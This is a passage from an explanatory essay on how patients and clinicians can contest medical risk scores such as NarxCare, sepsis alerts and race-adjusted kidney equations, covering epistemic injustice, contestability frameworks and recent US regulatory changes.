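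Hummel acknowledges that demanding evidence has its own danger. Fibromyalgia patients have persistent pain although the standard tests find nothing. A researcher who accepted only test results as evidence would dismiss these patients just as the doctors they complain about do.

### Disbelief before the software

Patients in pain struggled to be believed long before NarxCare. In *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, a commentary that shares its main title with Pozzi's paper, Gillett (2023) objects that Pozzi risks making ordinary clinical practice look free of injustice. Pozzi denies that she meant this, and the paper Gillett criticizes cites research showing that clinicians underestimate women's pain and undertreat Black patients. *Epistemic Injustice and Illness* (Kidd and Carel, 2017) describes a more general stereotype of ill people as too anxious or confused to report their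 own condition reliably.

Signs of this disbelief appear in medical records. *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* (2025) describes the same team's earlier study of notes from an academic outpatient clinic. Notes about Black patients contained more markers of doubt than notes about white patients. Clinicians more often reported Black patients' histories as hearsay, put the patients' words in quotation marks or used words that expressed doubt.

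Pozzi replies to Gillett that scores spread the harm further and leave patients fewer ways to recover from it. The contrast is smaller than she suggests, because a doctor's sceptical note also stays in the record and can influence the next doctor. But a score can also create suspicion where the doctor had none. Kathryn's gynaecologist had apparently been willing to treat her until the scores appeared, so her case is better evidence of what a score can do than one in which the doctor was suspicious from the start.

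### Who decides what "high risk" means

Pozzi's other argument concerns hermeneutical injustice, a disadvantage people suffer because shared concepts don't fit their experience or because no shared concept for it exists. Fricker's example of a missing concept is postnatal depression. Before doctors recognised it, women who had it often felt ashamed, as if they had failed as mothers, and couldn't explain what was wrong. Her example of a poorly fitting concept is from Edmund White's novel *A Boy's Own Story*, whose narrator doesn't recognise himself in what 1950s society believed about homosexuality.

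Pozzi argues that NarxCare creates a problem like the narrator's. Although "addiction" has a medical definition, the developers' choices of proxies, weights and thresholds determine who counts as being at high risk of misuse, and neither doctors nor patients can amend the result. She calls this an "unwarranted epistemic privilege". A doctor also decides what a CT scan means, but has the training to justify it.

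Pozzi then argues that this privilege gets in the way of communication. A patient can't explain away a score without knowing its basis, and the doctor can't tell whether the explanation would make a difference. She calls it "automated hermeneutical appropriation" when a system both fixes a meaning and blocks understanding in this way. It counts as an injustice only if it also puts people at a disadvantage, and she thinks the burden falls mainly on people who already have little say, such as those with addictions or complicated illnesses.

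A Narx Score measures how unusual a prescription history is, but a hurried reader may take it to mean that the patient is addicted. Opioid use disorder still has its medical criteria, such as craving and loss of control, and a doctor can ask Kathryn about these whatever her score. The software hasn't changed the concept of addiction, but a doctor who skips these questions has stopped applying that concept.

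Kathryn's story doesn't fit hermeneutical injustice well. Once she knew about the score, she understood what had happened and could explain it in a sentence, but she had no one with the power to change the record. Elizabeth Amirault, the hip patient in Indiana, comes closer to Fricker's cases. Doctors had refused her the opioid Percocet before, KFF Health News reports, but nobody had mentioned a Narx Score. She later found people discussing NarxCare in a Facebook group for chronic pain, and became convinced that her scores had harmed her care. In Fricker's account, women came to understand postnatal depression in a similar way, by comparing experiences. Amirault still can't tell which of the earlier refusals, if any, had to do with a score.

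The argument about meaning is more persuasive when applied to the purpose of these systems. Pozzi follows Oliva in claiming that PDMP platforms count as successful if doctors prescribe fewer opioids, whether or not patients are better off. Hummel agrees that this can happen, but treats it as a separate question from accuracy. However well a tool solves a problem, it can also change which problem people try to solve. If a clinic has come to aim for fewer prescriptions and no longer considers a patient's pain, a more accurate score won't help that patient.

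Software doesn't make that change inevitable, however. The VHA ordered reviews of patients with very high STORM scores but didn't require anyone to stop a prescription.

#### Why a better listener may not be enough

Fricker's remedy for hermeneutical injustice is a more attentive listener, who allows that a speaker may be struggling with inadequate concepts. Pozzi thinks this won't work for NarxCare because doctors depend on the score too. Doctors are responsible for the decision but can't make it independently of the system, so she concludes that they partly share the injustice.

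That probably understates what doctors can do, since some clinicians in the ethnography of NarxCare refused the scores or adapted them to their own judgment. A doctor who listened to Kathryn could have called the vet and written a prescription. But the next doctor and the pharmacist would still have seen the same score, and she would have had to persuade each of them too.

In *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) look beyond the individual doctor, arguing that people can't properly control medical AI unless developers and institutions address inequalities of power in how they build and use it. Hummel doubts that control requires epistemic justice. He thinks people in full control of a system could still put another good, such as a patient's safety, ahead of it in a particular case.

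### When a score supports the patient

A score can also help a patient whom a doctor would otherwise disbelieve. Suppose that a Black man with sickle cell disease, which causes attacks of severe pain, asks for opioids in an emergency department. The doctor suspects that he is seeking drugs to misuse, and would put the chance at 30%. If a well-calibrated score puts it at 2%, the man benefits when the doctor defers to the score. Even a score of 7%, which many systems would flag, would count in his favour if the doctor looked at the percentage and ignored the flag.

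A risk score shown only as a flag, without a percentage, does little to support most patients' word. The absence of Epic's flag barely lowered the estimated risk, so the more than 99% of patients without a flag gained almost no credibility, while the few with one stood to lose a great deal.

The man with sickle cell disease might not have a low NarxCare score either, because repeated attacks could take him to several emergency departments, each with a different prescriber. People whose illness already makes doctors suspicious may be the least likely to have a low score to support what they say.

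A patient asking for opioids needs a low score to be believed, but a low score can discredit a patient seeking urgent psychiatric care. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* describes a hypothetical patient who comes to a psychiatric emergency department with distressing suicidal thoughts. A model predicts little need for urgent care, based on an earlier diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, and staff refer the patient back to their usual clinic. Hummel raises the possibility that AI could lend people credibility, but concedes that their need for it may itself be a symptom of injustice.

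### What patients want to know and challenge

*What patients and caregivers want to know when consenting to the use of digital behavioural markers* (Sonig, Deeney and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 20 adolescents aged 12 to 17 and 20 caregivers, all parents, about software that infers moods or symptoms from data such as voice, movement and phone use. The table gives the share of each group that raised questions or concerns on each subject.

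| Subject | Adolescents | Caregivers |
|---|---|---|
| How the software reaches its inferences, the evidence for them, and how to contest them | 90% | 60% |
| Whether it improves care | 65% | 95% |
| Accuracy and trustworthiness | 60% | 80% |
| Privacy and misuse of data | 60% | 75% |
| Effect on the relationship with the doctor | 55% | 60% |
| Consent and control | 35% | 75% |

Adolescents may have cared more about contesting inferences because the inferences would be about them. One wanted to see which patterns the software had picked up, so that a person could check them and hear, "I actually don't do these things." A parent described a daughter who runs to cope with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In a rainy month she would stay indoors, and her phone data might suggest depression. Another parent, describing an ordinary appointment, worried about a doctor who hears that a patient is in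 pain every day but stops listening because the data show normal activity. This worry is close to Pozzi's testimonial argument.

These wishes are narrower than a demand to understand the algorithm. Nine adolescents and 12 caregivers said they didn't necessarily need to know how it worked and would trust their clinician's judgment. Kathryn needed to see the prescriptions behind her score and to reach someone who could remove the pets' drugs, but she didn't need to know the formula.

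The 90% includes any adolescent who raised a question about evidence or explanation, not just those who asked for a right to challenge the software. The families had come from a study of similar tools, and 18 of the 20 caregivers had at least a bachelor's degree. People with less education, or who had been refused treatment by a doctor because of a score, might have different priorities. *Cautious optimism* (2025), a study of public views on medical AI, nevertheless found related worries, including that the technology could silence people or undervalue what they say, and that its users could become less thorough.

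Sonig and colleagues note that clinics have no protocol for cases where the software's output and the clinician both contradict the patient, or where a validated output supports the patient against the clinician. They leave open whether patients should have the same right to dispute a validated algorithm as a doctor's assessment. It would make sense to treat disputes about facts differently from disputes about predictions. If a patient says a prescription was for her dog, someone can check, and the algorithm's accuracy is no reason to skip the check. If she accepts all the data but thinks her risk is lower than the score indicates, her word alone is much weaker evidence, and she may need an independent assessment to support it.

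## What must be open before a score can be contested

A patient needs access to different information depending on which part of the process she wants to challenge. If she thinks that a score exaggerates the risk of people like her, for example, she needs to know what happened to those people, which her own medical record doesn't contain.

### Five targets

| Target | What the challenger must see | Who can change it | What counts as success |
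|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The entries behind the score and where they came from | Whoever keeps the record | A correct record and a recalculated score |
| Model | Its inputs, and how its predictions compare with outcomes in similar patients | The developer, or a hospital able to adjust or replace it | A more accurate estimate for everyone like her |
| Threshold | The cut-off and the harms its authors weighed | The hospital or a guideline body | A different cut-off |
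| Use | What staff do when they see a flag | The clinician, hospital or insurer | A different response to the same score |
| Aim | What the institution wants to achieve and how it measures success | Managers, insurers or legislators | A different goal |

Ruth, an invented patient, has back pain from an old car accident. Her clinic's software puts her chance of an opioid overdose in the next year at 12%. The clinic flags everyone above 5% and refuses them opioids. Ruth's record wrongly lists an overdose four years ago that happened to another woman with the same name.

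If the clinic shows Ruth the entries behind her score, she will notice an admission to a hospital she has never visited, and the records office can remove it. Suppose her risk then falls to 6%, which is still above the threshold. Her record is now correct, but she still can't get her medication.

She might next argue that the model overestimates the risk of people with injuries like hers. To show this, she would need the outcomes of many such patients. If the model gave them an average risk of 6% and only 3% had an overdose, the developer or the hospital could recalibrate the model, and the flag would disappear for Ruth and many others. But she can't collect those figures herself, and the clinic can't give them to her if nobody has made the comparison.

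Even if 6% is a fair estimate, Ruth can object to the threshold. Refusing opioids at 5% makes sense only if preventing an overdose does 19 times as much good as a needless refusal does harm. With the values used earlier, 10 units of harm and 40 of good, the threshold would be 20%. The managers could raise the 5% threshold without changing the model. To argue with them, Ruth needs to know how they chose it, and they may have kept no record of that.

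Perhaps the clinic sensibly chose 5% as the threshold for offering naloxone, and only later began refusing opioids to the same patients. Ruth could then accept the score and the threshold but object to how the staff use them. Her doctor might make an exception for her, but only the clinic can change the rule for everyone.

The managers might reply that the rule works, because the clinic now prescribes a third fewer opioids. If that is their aim, Ruth's pain doesn't count against the rule. She would have to persuade them, or whoever sets their targets, to judge the clinic by its patients' pain and safety as well.

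### Thirteen things a patient might need to know

*The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (Ploug and Holm, 2020) lists, under four headings, thirteen pieces of information that a patient must have to contest a diagnosis that a doctor made with help from AI.

| Dimension | What the patient can ask |
|---|---|
| Use of data | What kinds of data did the system use, and where did they come from? |
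| Bias | What data did the developers train it on, who labelled them, and what tests for bias did it undergo? |
| Performance | How accurate is it, and how do we know? Which facts mattered most, what are the alternatives, and what would lead to a new decision? |
| Division of labour | What did the system do, what did the professionals do, and who is responsible? |

These questions are derived from patients' interests in privacy, in avoiding discrimination and in protecting themselves from harm. Most patients won't want all thirteen answers, so doctors only have to volunteer that they used AI advice. If Kathryn, the woman with the sick pets, had been told this, she would not have had to work out for herself that NarxCare was involved.

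None of this requires anyone to follow the model's calculations step by step. A hospital can report the error rates of a neural network that nobody fully understands, so it doesn't have to choose a simpler and perhaps less accurate model.

The list would help Ruth challenge the data and the model, and find out how far her doctor relied on the score. But it doesn't include who set the threshold or what the clinic is trying to achieve. Ploug and Holm suggest that people may need stronger protection in credit and law than in health care, because health care must serve the patient, while in credit and law the decision-maker's interests can conflict with the person's. A doctor who refuses opioids to protect a medical licence has a conflict of that kind. By Ploug and Holm's reasoning, then, a patient with an opioid score may need more than the thirteen answers.

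### Why an explanation may not be enough

Software that explains a model usually lists the facts that most influenced the model's output. *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (Ploug and Holm, 2025) compares such lists with questions that patients could reasonably ask, such as why the doctor followed the advice, or why a neighbour with the same symptoms got a different diagnosis. Such a list answers neither question, but it can still expose an error, such as a result from a test the patient never had.

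*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes contesting a decision from what computer scientists call recourse. A loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts the refusal and asks what to change, such as paying off a debt. One who contests the refusal argues that the lender was wrong to think she wouldn't repay.

There is a proof that common kinds of explanation, even combined with sound common sense, show only that the model is wrong about the person's case or one close to it. Suppose Ruth's explanation shows that her estimated overdose risk would be lower if she had used one more pharmacy. If using more pharmacies never makes an overdose less likely, at least one of the two estimates is wrong. But the error could be in the estimate for the hypothetical Ruth, in which case the real Ruth has no grounds for appeal.

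Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision by the decision-maker's own standards:

1. The data are wrong, and correcting them would change the decision. To find out, people need "what-if" access, meaning that they can enter different facts and see the result. Ruth would learn that removing the overdose isn't enough.
2. Equally good models disagree. If six of ten such models flag Ruth and four don't, at least four of the ten must be wrong about which side of the threshold her data put her on.
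3. A fact that the model doesn't use would change the decision. Perhaps Ruth's husband keeps her tablets locked away and hands her each dose.

#### From loans to patients

The third kind of evidence suits medicine well, because doctors already ask patients about facts that aren't in the record. Meehl's broken leg is a fact of this kind. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that considering more evidence never increases errors on average, but their proof assumes that people weigh the evidence perfectly, and clinicians who depart from a formula often don't.

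Disagreement between models is harder to use. A clinic normally has one model, and Ruth can't make the vendor build nine more. Even if the vendor did, and all ten estimates were close to the 5% threshold, that wouldn't show that she should have opioids. But at a well-chosen threshold the expected harm and benefit of refusing are equal, so this would be a good case for letting Ruth decide.

The theory also treats a decision as fully correct only if it matches the truth about the person. This works for a student accused of cheating or a patient flagged for sepsis, because there is already a fact to discover. But Ruth's score is about the future, and she can't prove that she won't have an overdose next year.

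Freiesleben and colleagues set aside disputes about thresholds and aims, which they class as ethical. They also assume that both sides want the same thing, as when a bank wants to lend to people who will repay. A clinic that wants to prescribe less could accept all of Ruth's evidence about her risk and still refuse her.

### Access to evidence

A person told "your risk score was 0.73" has an explanation but no way to check the number. Stewart (2026) uses this example in *Beyond Explanation* to argue that people need evidence they can test. Stewart describes five ways a challenge can fail. People may not know why they were refused, or they may know but be unable to verify the reason. They may have evidence but nowhere to take it, or face a reviewer who has no standards to apply. They may also win their challenge without anyone correcting the record.

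To support the argument, Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithms from 2012 to 2025, covering health care, credit, employment and four other fields. In the resolved cases, people who had obtained evidence about the system won 101 of 109 (93%), while people without it won 1 of 11 (9%). Among those with evidence, the quality of the explanation they received made no visible difference.

Stewart says these figures can't show that access causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure in strong cases. Stewart also counted borderline cases as having partial access if people could make specific, testable claims about the system, which made strong cases more likely to count as having evidence. Another 17 cases without access were still unresolved.

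The proposed remedy is similar to what-if access. After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to request a test version of the system, and could then try up to 50 changes to their data. In Stewart's example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42 on a hiring test with a pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71, and the employer has to justify the difference.

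The same experiment would prove much less in medicine, because age often does affect a patient's risk. If Ruth enters a younger age and her score falls, that isn't evidence of unfairness. Patients would learn more by testing disputed facts, or by checking that wording doesn't affect the score, for example by replacing "anxiety" with "anxiety symptoms". Thirty days is also too long for someone whose sepsis score is wrong tonight.

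A lender's refusal is easier to identify than a doctor's. The applicant asked for a loan and didn't get it, and in the United States the lender must give reasons. A doctor may suggest physiotherapy without mentioning a score or recording that it influenced the advice, which leaves the patient with no obvious decision to appeal.

Clinicians may have nowhere to take a complaint. In *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a pilot survey, some respondents asked whether health professionals would have the authority to challenge an AI system. They also suggested clear procedures and an independent body to support professionals who challenge one.

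### When the categories are the problem

Even when the data and the model are accurate and a patient gets a fair hearing, her illness may not fit any available category. *Contributory Injustice, Epistemic Calcification, and the Use of AI Systems in Healthcare* (Hardalupas, 2024) argues that AI makes such categories harder to change. Developers train a model on examples that people have already labelled, and hospitals then build their routines around its output. Hardalupas calls this hardening "epistemic calcification".

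Long COVID shows why it could matter that patients can challenge a model's categories as well as its output. Patients whose symptoms persisted found that doctors had no category for their condition, so they documented it themselves. A model trained on earlier diagnoses would also have lacked the category, and a patient who appealed its output would at best have received a different wrong label.

Hardalupas also discusses a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It used future medical costs as a proxy for medical need. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because the health system spent less on them. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A patient could not have found the error in her own file, because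 her costs might have been recorded correctly.

Hardalupas therefore argues that the right to appeal against a result is not enough, and that people should also challenge the program's aim by asking whether it exists to help patients or to save money. But the same study is evidence against the idea that software fixes categories permanently, because predicting a combination of health and cost instead of cost alone reduced the bias by 84%. Doctors' categories can also be very slow to change without any software, as the first long COVID patients discovered.

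### Taking race out of the kidney equation

For more than twenty years, American laboratories adjusted estimates of kidney function according to whether a patient was Black. The challenge to this practice succeeded and also changed decisions hospitals had already made.

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate, roughly how many millilitres of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Measuring it directly is slow, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. The estimate, or eGFR, describes how well the kidneys work now rather than the chance of a future event, but doctors apply thresholds to it as they do to a risk score.

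The older equations made a Black patient's eGFR about 16–18% higher than that of anyone else with the same results, according to ConsultantLive. In the 2009 version from the research group CKD-EPI, the multiplier was 1.159. In 2021 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new CKD-EPI equation that uses only creatinine, age and sex. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 mg/dL, it is

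eGFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age.

(For women, 0.7 replaces 0.9, and the result is multiplied by 1.012.)

The difference matters for transplants, because an American patient who isn't on dialysis can start to build up waiting time for a kidney only when their eGFR is 20 or lower. The table shows the results for a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.7 mg/dL.

| | 2009 equation | 2021 equation |
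|---|---|---|
| If he is Black | 20.8 | 19.1 |
| If he is not | 18.0 | 19.1 |

Under the old equation, a white man with this blood test could start building up waiting time and a Black man could not. If the Black man's kidney function were falling by one point a year, he would qualify about 20 months later under the old equation than under the new one.

#### Giving back the time

In July 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, barred hospitals from using race-based equations. This helped future patients but did not restore the time lost by those already waiting. In December its board voted unanimously to make hospitals correct this, as OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* explains. Every kidney programme had a year from January 2023 to check its whole waiting list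 and request earlier waiting-time start dates for the Black patients who qualified (Poff, 2025, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*).

The hospitals had to find proof. A sample letter to patients from the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance (2023) asks for an old laboratory report with a creatinine result and a race-based eGFR above 20 that falls to 20 or less when recalculated. The 50-year-old man's blood test would qualify. Someone who rarely saw a doctor might have no such report and so be unable to recover the time.

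By June 2025, 21,119 patients had received credit for extra waiting time, HealthDay reports. The median gain was 1.7 years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), while the usual wait for a kidney is three to five years. These figures come from a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, which compared transplant rates before and after the order. Mass General Brigham, where some of the researchers work, reports that the order was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. Because the study wasn't a randomised trial, other changes over the same period could explain part of the increase.

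The remedy still depends on race, which the new equation removed. Poff notes that only candidates registered as Black or African American are eligible, and that hospitals must now have a written procedure for confirming each candidate's race. Commenters on the rule worried that it could exclude candidates with multi-ethnic backgrounds. This partly supports Hardalupas, since a category can stay in use after the formula that made it important is replaced.

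#### Accuracy and other patients

The multiplier in the older equations came from studies in which Black participants had higher measured kidney function, on average, than others with the same creatinine. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, by Jain, Brooks and colleagues (2023), quotes a professional body's objection that leaving race out consistently underestimates Black patients' kidney function. The professional body warned that this could lead to diagnoses of kidney disease in people who don't have it, and to dialysis or transplants before patients need them.

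Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed the 2021 equation, found that it underestimates Black patients' kidney function by a median of 3.6 points, almost as much as the 2009 equation had overestimated it (3.7 points). As with any threshold, whether the change is an improvement depends on which error does more harm. An overestimate can add years to the wait for a transplant, while an underestimate can cause someone with mild disease needless worry or lead to a lower drug dose than they need. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made the estimates more accurate for both Black and non-Black patients.

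The 2021 equation is somewhat less accurate for other patients. It overestimates their kidney function by a median of 3.9 points, compared with 0.5 for the old equation. In the example, a white man's eGFR rises from 18.0 to 19.1. If his kidney function were falling by one point a year, he would qualify for waiting time about 14 months later than under the old equation.

The order to correct waiting times could also have moved other candidates down the list. ConsultantLive reports no significant change in transplants from deceased donors among candidates who weren't Black, but a study could easily miss a small loss. Other candidates outnumber Black candidates by more than two to one, so even if all 5.3 extra transplants would otherwise have gone to them, they would have lost only about 2.4 per 1,000. Overall transplant rates also rose slightly during the study, which may have offset any loss.

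#### Why patients could rarely have done this alone

The equation was public, so anyone could see the multiplier and recalculate an old result from a creatinine value. Bamboo Health hasn't published enough for anyone to do the same with NarxCare. Researchers could also compare the equation with direct measurements of kidney function, which didn't depend on what doctors had believed or done. OPTN could order every transplant hospital in the country to change its practice and search its records. A hospital acting alone could switch equations, as the one in the sample letter did in 2021, but until 2023 it had no national rule for restoring lost waiting time.

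An individual patient had little beyond the public formula. Many laboratory reports listed separate results for Black patients, but a patient had to know what the second number meant. One researcher told Jain and colleagues about interviewing women whose care had involved a different calculator. Most did not know that it used race or ethnicity until they went through it with the researcher.

A patient who did notice the multiplier would still have had trouble winning an appeal on accuracy. The old equation overestimated kidney function for Black patients on average, but that didn't show it overestimated hers. She would have needed a direct measurement, which few patients get, and it might have shown that her kidney function was above 20. The argument that succeeded was about how to treat a whole group when every available estimate has errors, which an appeal over one patient's result could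 not have settled.

The original order required hospitals to tell all candidates about the policy, but not whether each one qualified, so a patient could miss even the correction. Since September 2025, under OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025), hospitals have had to tell candidates whether they found supporting records and whether any request for extra waiting time succeeded. A patient named Evans told Good Morning America that she was shocked by the letter she received in 2023. Her wait had officially begun in April 2019, but under the new calculation it would have begun in 2015.

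## Rules on whether clinicians can inspect and overrule a score

A clinician who doubts a score needs enough information to check it, and some protection if she overrules it and the patient comes to harm. American rules deal mainly with the information she needs, and the most detailed of these rules is about to end.

### When software escapes device regulation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and a device can be software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions that such software must meet:

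1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing or continuous glucose readings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

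The independent-review condition concerns what the software is intended for, so software could still qualify even if a doctor followed every recommendation without reading the explanation. The FDA says developers may need to run usability tests in some cases, but it does not generally expect proof that users catch errors.

To meet the condition, the agency recommends that developers describe the inputs, the general method, the data it is based on and the results of validation studies, including any patient groups for whom performance is untested or varies widely. The output should identify missing data. These recommendations apply to proprietary software, but they don't include disclosing the full formula, and developers may choose another way to make independent review possible.

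Because independent review takes time, the FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the independent-review condition. It also notes that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. The FDA lists a sepsis alarm as an example of a device. Hospitals can still use such alarms, but the FDA intends to oversee them.

#### What changed in 2026

The FDA issued new guidance on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment, and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. It replaced a version from September 2022. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, compare the two. The main differences for risk scores are these:

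| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score for a specific disease | A device | Statement deleted; the FDA won't enforce device rules for some scores |
| Software that identifies possible opioid addiction | Listed as a device | Example deleted |
| Sepsis alarm | A device | A device |
| Description of the method | Plain-language account of the algorithm | A summary, at a level of detail that suits the user |

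The FDA still holds that software giving one specific output, such as a risk score, fails the conditions for exemption from its device rules. But it will not enforce those rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other condition. One of its examples of such software predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicted a heart problem within 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that nobody can tell how far beyond 24 hours a prediction must look to avoid enforcement, and that the agency can withdraw this leniency at any time. They also warn that risk scores that have not been properly validated may endanger patients.

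### NarxCare and the independent-review condition

NarxCare easily meets the exemption's condition that software not analyse medical images or signals, because it analyses prescription records. It is less clear whether it only supports a recommendation. The 2022 version of FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* gave the example of an opioid program that looked for possible addiction using medical information, family history, prescription patterns and geographical data. NarxCare differs from that program because its published inputs include no family history or geographical data, and it estimates the risk of overdose rather than diagnosing addiction. But the 2022 guidance also treated any risk score for a specific condition as a device, which made NarxCare's exemption hard to defend.

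Since January 2026 the company has had a better case. The Overdose Risk Score resembles the FDA's heart example because it concerns a future event, not an emergency. A doctor who sees a high score has several reasonable options, such as prescribing naloxone alongside the opioid, so "only one option" is an odd description. But the same is true of the heart example, which suggests the FDA doesn't read the phrase strictly.

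The Narx Scores have a stronger case than the Overdose Risk Score on independent review. A doctor can compare a Narx Score with the prescription list on the same screen, and Bamboo Health's manuals explain most of the arithmetic. For the Overdose Risk Score, the company publishes the inputs and their percentage weights, which is probably enough to describe the general approach. The validation results are a bigger problem, because the company's figures for the revised model are hard to reconcile with one another, and a doctor can't work out from them how often the score will be wrong about her patients. The ambiguous 000 that NarxCare shows when it lacks data also goes against the FDA's advice.

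Specialists have had trouble getting this information. In March 2022, a year before the company's overview for clinicians appeared, the president of the California Society of Addiction Medicine (2022) wrote to California's prescription-monitoring program to request information about the parts of NarxCare that generate risk scores. The society strongly supported prescription monitoring.

#### Two petitions

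In spring 2023 the Center for U.S. Policy, a non-profit organisation, petitioned the FDA to declare NarxCare a misbranded device, send Bamboo Health a warning letter, start a mandatory recall and tell clinicians not to use the scores. Lynn Webster, a pain specialist and one of the petitioners, told Anson in *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market* that doctors need enough information about a score to "override it and make their own judgements", and that he could find none publicly available. Bamboo Health maintained that NarxCare was expressly exempt from FDA regulation, according to Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023).

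The FDA rejected the petition on 21 July 2023 as "not within the scope" of the petition process, probably because the petitioners had mostly asked for enforcement action. The agency did not rule on whether NarxCare is a device. The rejection came while the 2022 guidance was in force, when the argument for regulating NarxCare was strongest.

In March 2025, the Doctor Patient Forum, a group for people with chronic pain, asked the FDA to classify NarxCare as a medical device and regulate it, instead of asking for a recall. *CDRH Petitions*, the FDA's public list, showed no answer as of April 2026. By then the FDA had deleted the two passages that would have helped the group most.

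The FDA also faced objections that its 2022 guidance was too restrictive. In February 2023 a coalition of companies and other groups interested in decision support petitioned the agency to rescind the guidance and follow the wording of the Cures Act more closely. That July the legal scholar Barbara Evans argued in another petition that the guidance violated the First Amendment by regulating physicians' professional speech. The FDA answered both petitions in January 2025 and loosened the guidance a year later.

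Hall Render's *FDA Requests Input on Non-Device Software Functions and Patient Safety* (2026) notes that adverse events do not have to be reported for software outside the device rules. If NarxCare is exempt from those rules, nobody has to report the harm it does, including to patients like Kathryn, whose pets' drugs raised her scores. In a 2024 report, the FDA found more benefits than risks from non-device software, but acknowledged that harms might be underrepresented because reporting is not mandatory. The agency collected comments for an updated report until August 2026.

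### The end of the federal disclosure rule

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for electronic health records. Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule* reports that certified systems support care at more than 96% of American hospitals. From January 2025, a developer whose certified software offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about the tool, which ONC called source attributes. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was for, its known risks and training data, how well it performed and how the developer would maintain it.

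The rule applied to tools that a developer supplied with its certified records system, such as Epic's sepsis model and opioid score. It probably did not cover NarxCare where a state's PDMP supplied the scores. It also set no minimum for accuracy, so a hospital could have learned from the attributes that 93% of a tool's flags were false and still switched it on.

ONC has now withdrawn the attributes requirement in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a deregulatory rule known as HTI-5. The rule also ends developers' duty to apply risk management to predictive tools. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria, but the final rule removes only 14, according to Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review for Congress, gives the rule's effective date as 28 December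 2026, with a few amendments following on 1 January. The old requirement was therefore still formally in force in early December.

Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited as reasons a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy on deregulating AI. The first reason has some support. Reading how QCancer's developers had built and tested it had no detectable effect on British GPs' decisions. But the information could also be useful outside appointments. A hospital committee choosing between two sepsis models could compare their attributes, and a clinician accused of ignoring an alert could show how often such alerts were wrong. Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts, although a small hospital has less bargaining power.

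### A duty not to discriminate

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the US health department added a rule about "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers paper checklists as well as software. Since 1 May 2025, hospitals and other covered organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the wider rule's extension to gender identity, which left the duties on race, age and disability in place.

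The rule does not ban inputs that directly measure a protected trait, such as sex or age. NarxCare's revised overdose score uses both, so a hospital that relies on it should identify it and consider what to do. The hospital might tell staff how much of a score can come from sex and age alone, or let them disregard the score when those two inputs account for it. The duty to search for tools covers only direct measures of a protected trait, so it does not cover the number of pharmacies a patient uses, even if that number tends to raise the scores of disabled patients who see many specialists. A hospital could still break the general ban on discrimination by using the score.

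Withdrawing the source attributes makes this duty harder to carry out, because they included whether a predictive tool used race, sex or age. A hospital will now have to ask the vendor for this information. Section 1557 also does not give individual clinicians a right to override a score. The organisation has to reduce the risk, and it can decide how.

### State laws on who decides

Several states have passed laws that keep a human responsible for decisions made with AI. Texas has allowed practitioners to use AI for diagnosis since September 2025 if they act within their licence, review the records the AI creates and tell patients they are using it. Since January 2025, insurers in California have been able to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary only if a licensed professional makes that decision. Georgia's HB 887, a 2024 bill that did not become law, would have gone further by requiring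 meaningful review of AI-based health care decisions by someone with authority to override them.

Making a clinician responsible for a decision does not protect her from discipline by her employer. Melissa Beebe, the nurse in Sacramento, needed a doctor's approval to override a sepsis alert. The Texas law does not protect clinicians from discipline for overriding an alert, and the California law concerns insurers. Another California law bars hospitals from retaliating against staff who report unsafe care. It might protect a nurse who complained about the alerts, but it may not protect one who refused to follow the protocol.

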